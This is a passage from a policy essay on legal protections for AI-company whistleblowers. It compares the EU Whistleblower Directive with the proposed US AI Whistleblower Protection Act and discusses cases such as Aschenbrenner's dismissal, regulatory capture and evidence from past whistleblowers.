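Strict secrecy can lead to leaks. Security researchers who find a software flaw commonly report it privately and give the maker time to fix it before they publish. Someone who finds a dangerous capability in an AI model but has no reporting route she trusts may publish too early, alerting attackers before anyone has prepared a defence. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, by a journalist who worked on Edward Snowden's leaks from the US National Security Agency, reports that whistleblowers usually come to the media only as a last resort, and that almost all of those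 the journalist had dealt with had already tried an official channel. These are one reporter's recollections, and they leave out people whose complaints were resolved through official channels. Still, they suggest that companies could prevent some leaks by dealing properly with the first complaint.

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its contracts. Transformer criticises the policy because reports go through the legal department, which would also have to defend the company against the person reporting.

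### Warnings with and without documents

The Right to Warn letter contained no specific allegation against any company. One signatory, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, wrote that he had nothing he currently wanted to warn about and had signed because he thought every frontier lab should guarantee the right. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in AI, endorsed the letter. Their support was good evidence that experts took the risks seriously, but they could not vouch for what had happened inside OpenAI.

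Casey Newton was unimpressed by the letter. In *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published the same day in his technology newsletter Platformer, he noted that Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times story, that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Newton conceded that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges felt so thin.

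The complaint turned out to have substance. According to Warren and Trahan, Microsoft had tested the then-unreleased GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022, before OpenAI's safety board had approved it, and Microsoft reversed its denial after further press scrutiny. A reader on 4 June had no way to know this and had to weigh a former employee's word, partly about what other people believed, against a flat denial from one of the largest companies in the world.

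Vox had the exit agreements and could show Altman's signature on them, and these documents settled the dispute within a week. If the only evidence had been two people's conflicting recollections, the dispute could have stayed open for years, as Aschenbrenner's has. But an employee whose proof is a set of attack prompts can't publish it safely.

A journalist can partly avoid this problem by describing a document without printing it, or by looking for a second source. In July 2024 the Post reported that OpenAI had rushed the testing of GPT-4o. The report relied on employees' accounts of missed procedures and contained nothing useful to an attacker. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners", although it conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. But readers had to trust the newspaper's judgement of its sources. A journalist may also be unable to tell whether a technical test result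 is alarming.

Personal sacrifice can also make a warning more believable. Kokotajlo was ready to lose a large amount of equity to speak, so he is unlikely to have done it for money, though a sincere person can still be wrong about the danger.

A regulator can examine the evidence without publishing it. The whistleblowers who complained to the SEC gave it the contracts, which it could compare with its own rules. It would need different expertise to assess a cyberattack evaluation. Even with that expertise, if the agency said nothing, the employee and the public would not know whether it had found nothing wrong or had never looked.

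### Article 15 of the EU Whistleblower Directive

European law gives a more exact answer than the letter did to when an employee may go public. Article 15 of the EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, protects a person who publicly discloses a breach of the EU laws it covers if any one of these conditions holds:

- She has already reported to the authorities, either directly or after an internal report, and no appropriate action followed in time. The limit is generally three months, and authorities can take six in justified cases. An internal report alone is not enough.
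- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for instance because the damage could be irreversible.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that a report to the authorities would expose her to retaliation or would probably not work, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence or an authority may be colluding with the offender.

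These conditions supply much of what the fourth principle lacked, including a deadline and a court that can decide whether the employee's belief was reasonable. The Directive can also excuse her for disclosing trade secrets if she had reasonable grounds to think that doing so was necessary to reveal the breach. The US immunity, by contrast, covers only confidential disclosures.

The Directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. Before then, an employee of an AI company had to fit her concern under another EU law, such as one on product safety or data protection. Her concern must still involve a breach, but the Directive counts conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules as well as conduct that violates them.

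The tester in the earlier hypothetical might therefore be better protected in Dublin than in San Francisco. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Releasing a model with safeguards that the company's own testers consider useless could well break that duty. If she reasonably believed that an attack on critical infrastructure was imminent, she could go straight to a newspaper. She would still have to decide whether to show the reporter the prompts, and a court might later ask whether she had needed to.

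## The proposal to protect reports to government but not to the press

The main American proposal for AI whistleblowers, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or AIWPA, is narrower than the EU Directive. It would not protect an employee who went to a newspaper, no matter how long officials had ignored her. Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with two fellow Republicans and three Democrats. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House.

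The bill would forbid employers to retaliate against people who report certain AI problems to the government or inside the company. It would cover far more people than California's SB 53 does, including contractors as well as current and former employees, at almost any business.

### What the bill would protect

A worker would need a reasonable belief that she was reporting one of these:

- A violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI.
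- An inadequate response by the company to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI, whether the threat is to national security or to the public's health or safety. The company need not have broken any law.
- A lapse in security that could allow someone, including a foreign government, to steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system. She would not have to show what the thief might do with it.

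The danger standard already exists in the law that protects federal employees. According to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have not required an imminent catastrophe before an employee may speak up. The tester in the earlier hypothetical would therefore probably qualify, because her company's own testers distrust its safeguards against a serious danger. The damage need not approach SB 53's billion-dollar threshold, and she could qualify even though a human directs the attacks.

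Bullock and Arnold argue that a law for AI workers has to cover dangers that are not illegal, because courts are slow to catch up with new technology. Their example is Napster, the file-sharing service founded in 1999. By the time courts had ruled on it, sites with slightly different technology had appeared. Lower courts found those sites legal, and the Supreme Court did not reverse them until 2005. But they also expect that the bill would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms. An employee who thinks her company is on course to build something it can't control, but has no test result to support this, might not be protected.

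An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary had not decided the case within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back with her seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or make her go to arbitration first.

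### Aschenbrenner's two documents

Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal makes a good test of the bill, because his security memo and his brainstorming document would fare very differently under it.

The memo warned that foreign actors could steal OpenAI's model weights or key algorithmic secrets, which is almost exactly the security lapse that the bill describes. The bill clearly covers the weights, but it may not cover algorithmic secrets, because its definition refers to an "artificial system" and a training method is not obviously a system. Bullock and Arnold read the bill as covering both.

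Aschenbrenner says he showed the memo to a few colleagues, a couple of company leaders and later a couple of board members. Under the bill, the leaders would be proper recipients if they supervised him or could act on the problem, but colleagues without that authority would not. The directors' status is less clear, because the bill protects a report to someone "working for the employer" who can investigate or address the misconduct, and OpenAI could argue that an outside director does not work for it. A court might well reject this argument, since directors can overrule everyone else in the company, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding the word "director".

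If the memo was protected, the official warning he says HR gave him for it would probably be unlawful. A dismissal would probably be unlawful too if the warning contributed to it, unless OpenAI could show that it would have fired him anyway. The bill takes its burdens of proof from the federal law on aviation whistleblowers, which, like SB 53, requires clear and convincing evidence from the employer.

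The bill would not protect him for sharing the brainstorming document, because he sent it to three outside researchers and the bill doesn't cover disclosures to people like them. Sending it to a senator probably wouldn't have helped, because by his own description it contained ideas about preparedness and did not report that OpenAI had ignored a particular danger. If sharing it had been the only reason OpenAI fired him, the firing would have been lawful. His case would therefore depend heavily on whether someone at OpenAI really told him that the earlier warning was why this was "a firing and not a warning". He could at least demand the HR records in a lawsuit.

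### Trade secrets and legal dangers

The AIWPA has no clause on trade secret liability. This matters most to someone like the tester, who has found a danger but no violation. The AIWPA would bar her company from firing her for telling a federal agency about the model, but the company might still sue her for the test data she handed over, because the Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity only for reporting a suspected violation of law.

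Her lawyer could point out that the AIWPA defines a failure to respond to a serious danger as an "AI violation". That argument is weak, because the bill only forbids companies to punish people who report such a failure and does not require companies to respond to the danger.

The gap could also put her job at risk. The bill protects only a "lawful act", and the company could argue that disclosing trade secrets without immunity was not lawful. She has a stronger defense if the company sues her for breaking her nondisclosure agreement, and Bullock and Arnold think the ban on waivers clearly resolves that issue. But a trade secret claim doesn't depend on a contract. A cautious lawyer might tell her to describe the danger without disclosing the data, which would make her report harder to believe. Congress could solve the problem by extending the trade secret immunity to every report that the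 AIWPA protects.

### Why leave out the press?

Bullock and Arnold defend limiting who can receive protected reports as a way to balance safety against companies' legitimate interest in their secrets. They argue that a broader law might let disgruntled employees steal from a former employer with impunity and give important technical secrets to its competitors. They call the AIWPA's limit sensible, though they accept that it leaves disclosures to the media and watchdog groups unprotected. They also stress that the bill requires little of companies, which need only refrain from punishing people who lawfully report to the government.

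The worry about competitors applies to weights and training methods, but hardly to news that a company skipped a safety test. Congress could protect an employee who told a reporter about a skipped test, for instance by allowing her to go public if officials had failed to act, provided that she withheld hazardous details. The AIWPA has no deadline like the one in the EU Directive, so an agency could ignore a report indefinitely and the employee would still risk her job by going to the press.

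Federal employees have more freedom under the same danger standard. FEDweek's *Whistleblower Protection* explains that they may also tell "others" about a substantial and specific danger, unless a law forbids the disclosure or an executive order keeps the information secret for reasons of defence or foreign affairs. A tester in a government laboratory could therefore sometimes tell a journalist about a danger when a tester at OpenAI could not. The narrower approach also has precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* includes a law on the use of certain federal funds that combines the danger standard with a fixed list of recipients, such as members of Congress, regulators, supervisors and courts.

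The AIWPA protects reports to any member of Congress, who can pass them to the press. In 2024, for example, Grassley's office gave The Washington Post the letter in which whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's contracts. An employee could lawfully report a serious danger to a senator, who might then decide that the public should know. The employee would still be protected but would lose control over what became public. The senator's staff might also be no better than a newspaper at spotting details that would help an attacker.

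### Progress in Congress

Neither AIWPA bill had become law by early December 2026. *The Future of AI Regulation*, Smulison's article for the National Whistleblower Center, lists both as pending. They will lapse if the current Congress ends in January 2027 without passing them.

In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, tried a faster route by filing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. They say the amendment extended the protections to contractors, although the original AIWPA already covers them. It was one of a great many amendments in the Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June, each of which the Senate ordered to "lie on the table", meaning that a senator had filed it but the chamber had not taken it up.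 The amendment had not become law by early December either.

A competing draft, the Great American AI Act, is much weaker on whistleblowing. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on 4 June, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but says Congress should not pass it as written. One defect he finds is that its whistleblower section protects only reports of violations of federal law. California already protects those, so the section would add little for most people who build frontier models. Trahan's office has signalled it may be willing to fix this.

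The draft could leave some employees worse off. It would block state laws "specifically regulating" AI development for three years, including SB 53, even on the narrowest reading Bullock discusses. If SB 53's whistleblower provisions were blocked too, a safety tester in California would lose her right to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, and would get no federal equivalent.

In July the draft's sponsors and other House members introduced a smaller bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require audits and incident reports from developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A month later, a Democratic congressman was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).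 By 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### Who would receive the report?

The AIWPA would protect a report to "the appropriate regulatory official", but it would not create such an official, and no federal agency has general responsibility for dangerous AI models. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products, so in the original hypothetical, where the company misstates its test results, the tester could report to the FTC. If the company had kept quiet about the results, it would be much less clear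 which agency could act.

The closest thing to a specialist office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, move it out of the non-regulatory standards agency it now belongs to, and put it in charge of rules on transparency and independent audits.

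Bullock argues for this spending because he thinks AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and perhaps within two. If that happens, he expects the country to need serious regulation, and he expects that only the federal government will have the money, expertise and constitutional authority to carry it out. An agency cannot acquire that competence in days or even months, so he thinks the government should start building it now. The argument holds even if one doubts the two-year date, because a trained staff costs little compared with the harm from an unprepared response.

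Bullock's example of an unprepared government is an order about Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to the model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public altogether. Without saying whether the decision was right, Bullock criticizes officials for apparently being caught by surprise by a vulnerability in the model, improvising with legal powers designed for other purposes, and giving the company no due process. An early warning from an insider might have given them time to find a milder remedy, but only if someone in government could have judged how serious the flaw was.

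Bullock also doubts that the Commerce Department would make this work a priority. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns and, unlike some other cabinet members, had not publicly changed his mind by July. Bullock argues that Congress should create the legal powers anyway, so that they exist when officials want to use them. That is reasonable for audits, which can wait for a better secretary, but an employee with an urgent warning needs someone competent to read it now.

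The White House has since set up a temporary task force on AI. In October 2026 Donald Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he has overseen a large whistleblower programme. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported in mid-October that the task force had adopted its charter. The task force has a 120-day term and committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and enforcement and accountability, according to 杨, in *美国人工智能事务主管：负责任开发AI的建议将很快发布*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Employees might be able to take warnings to the reporting committee, which is under the Pentagon's technology chief, but its name alone does not show that it will accept them. The task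 force's term should also end in about February 2027, which leaves little time to earn the trust of frightened employees.

### Capture

Even an agency with enough experts could be subject to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how this might happen. The experts most often mentioned companies' power to set the policy agenda. Some mentioned information management, in which companies control what officials learn. An agency that depends on the companies for its facts, and perhaps for its future staff, might fail to act on a warning or accept the company's explanation too easily. The interviews make this plausible, but they do not show that any agency has suppressed a warning about AI.

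Secrecy makes regulatory capture harder to detect. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures while lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. Security may justify keeping such measures secret, but outsiders then cannot tell whether officials are supervising the companies or deferring to them. Confidential whistleblower reports create the same problem.

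Tips from employees are one of the few sources of information that a company does not control. Bullock describes how auditors whom AI companies choose and pay would compete to cause their clients the least trouble. An employee who reports her own employer has no such incentive. Officials can also learn from her report what to ask the next company, so an agency that takes tips seriously should become more expert over time. But it needs some experts at the start, or it won't understand the early reports well enough to learn from them.

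The AIWPA also gives an insider a choice of recipients. If she thinks the Commerce Department is too friendly with her employer, she can go to the Justice Department or to a member of the opposition party in Congress. A company would find it hard to capture all of them. A member of Congress can at least demand answers from an agency that has done nothing, even if congressional staff cannot test a model.

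Building a secure channel that protects people's identities is easier than ensuring that someone acts on their reports. In November 2025 the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, opened an encrypted online tool that lets people report suspected breaches anonymously and still answer follow-up questions.

### What past whistleblowers did

The best evidence on how whistleblowers choose between routes comes from other industries. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly sampled 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and include fraud, safety violations and intelligence leaks.

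Half of the whistleblowers made their first report outside the organisation, and at least 83% made their last one outside. This shift fits the idea that people go outside when internal reports fail, but that idea cannot explain the half who went outside first. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and between 40% and 83% doubted whether a report would lead to action. The study gives ranges because the record is often unclear.

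For an AI agency, employees' doubt that officials will listen may matter as much as retaliation does. The AIWPA would reduce the fear of being fired, but it would do nothing for an employee who expects officials to ignore her. Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office have enough staff to process tips properly, accept anonymous reports, and advise people who are unsure whether they have grounds to report. They also recommend paying whistleblowers a share of any penalty, but that would not help the tester, because there is normally no penalty without a violation.

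Because the sample comes from lists of well-known whistleblowers, it leaves out people whose reports had no effect and people who kept quiet. Famous cases may also involve more retaliation than ordinary ones, or more disclosures to the press. Beri and Baker count both regulators and journalists as external recipients, so their figures cannot show which of the two gets better results.

They treat the SEC's programme as both a model and a warning about workload. It pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and by mid-2025 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people, according to Bullock and Arnold. In fiscal 2024 the agency received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people. Most awards are for tips from earlier years, and a useful tip need not earn one, so the ratio is not a success rate. Critics cited by Beri and Baker say that only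 30 to 50 employees sift the tips. At the 2024 volume, each would handle at least about 500 a year.

An AI office would probably receive far fewer tips, because frontier developers employ far fewer people than the financial markets do. But each tip might take much longer to check. Someone assessing the tester's report would need the skill to repeat her tests and access to the model, preferably before the company released it.
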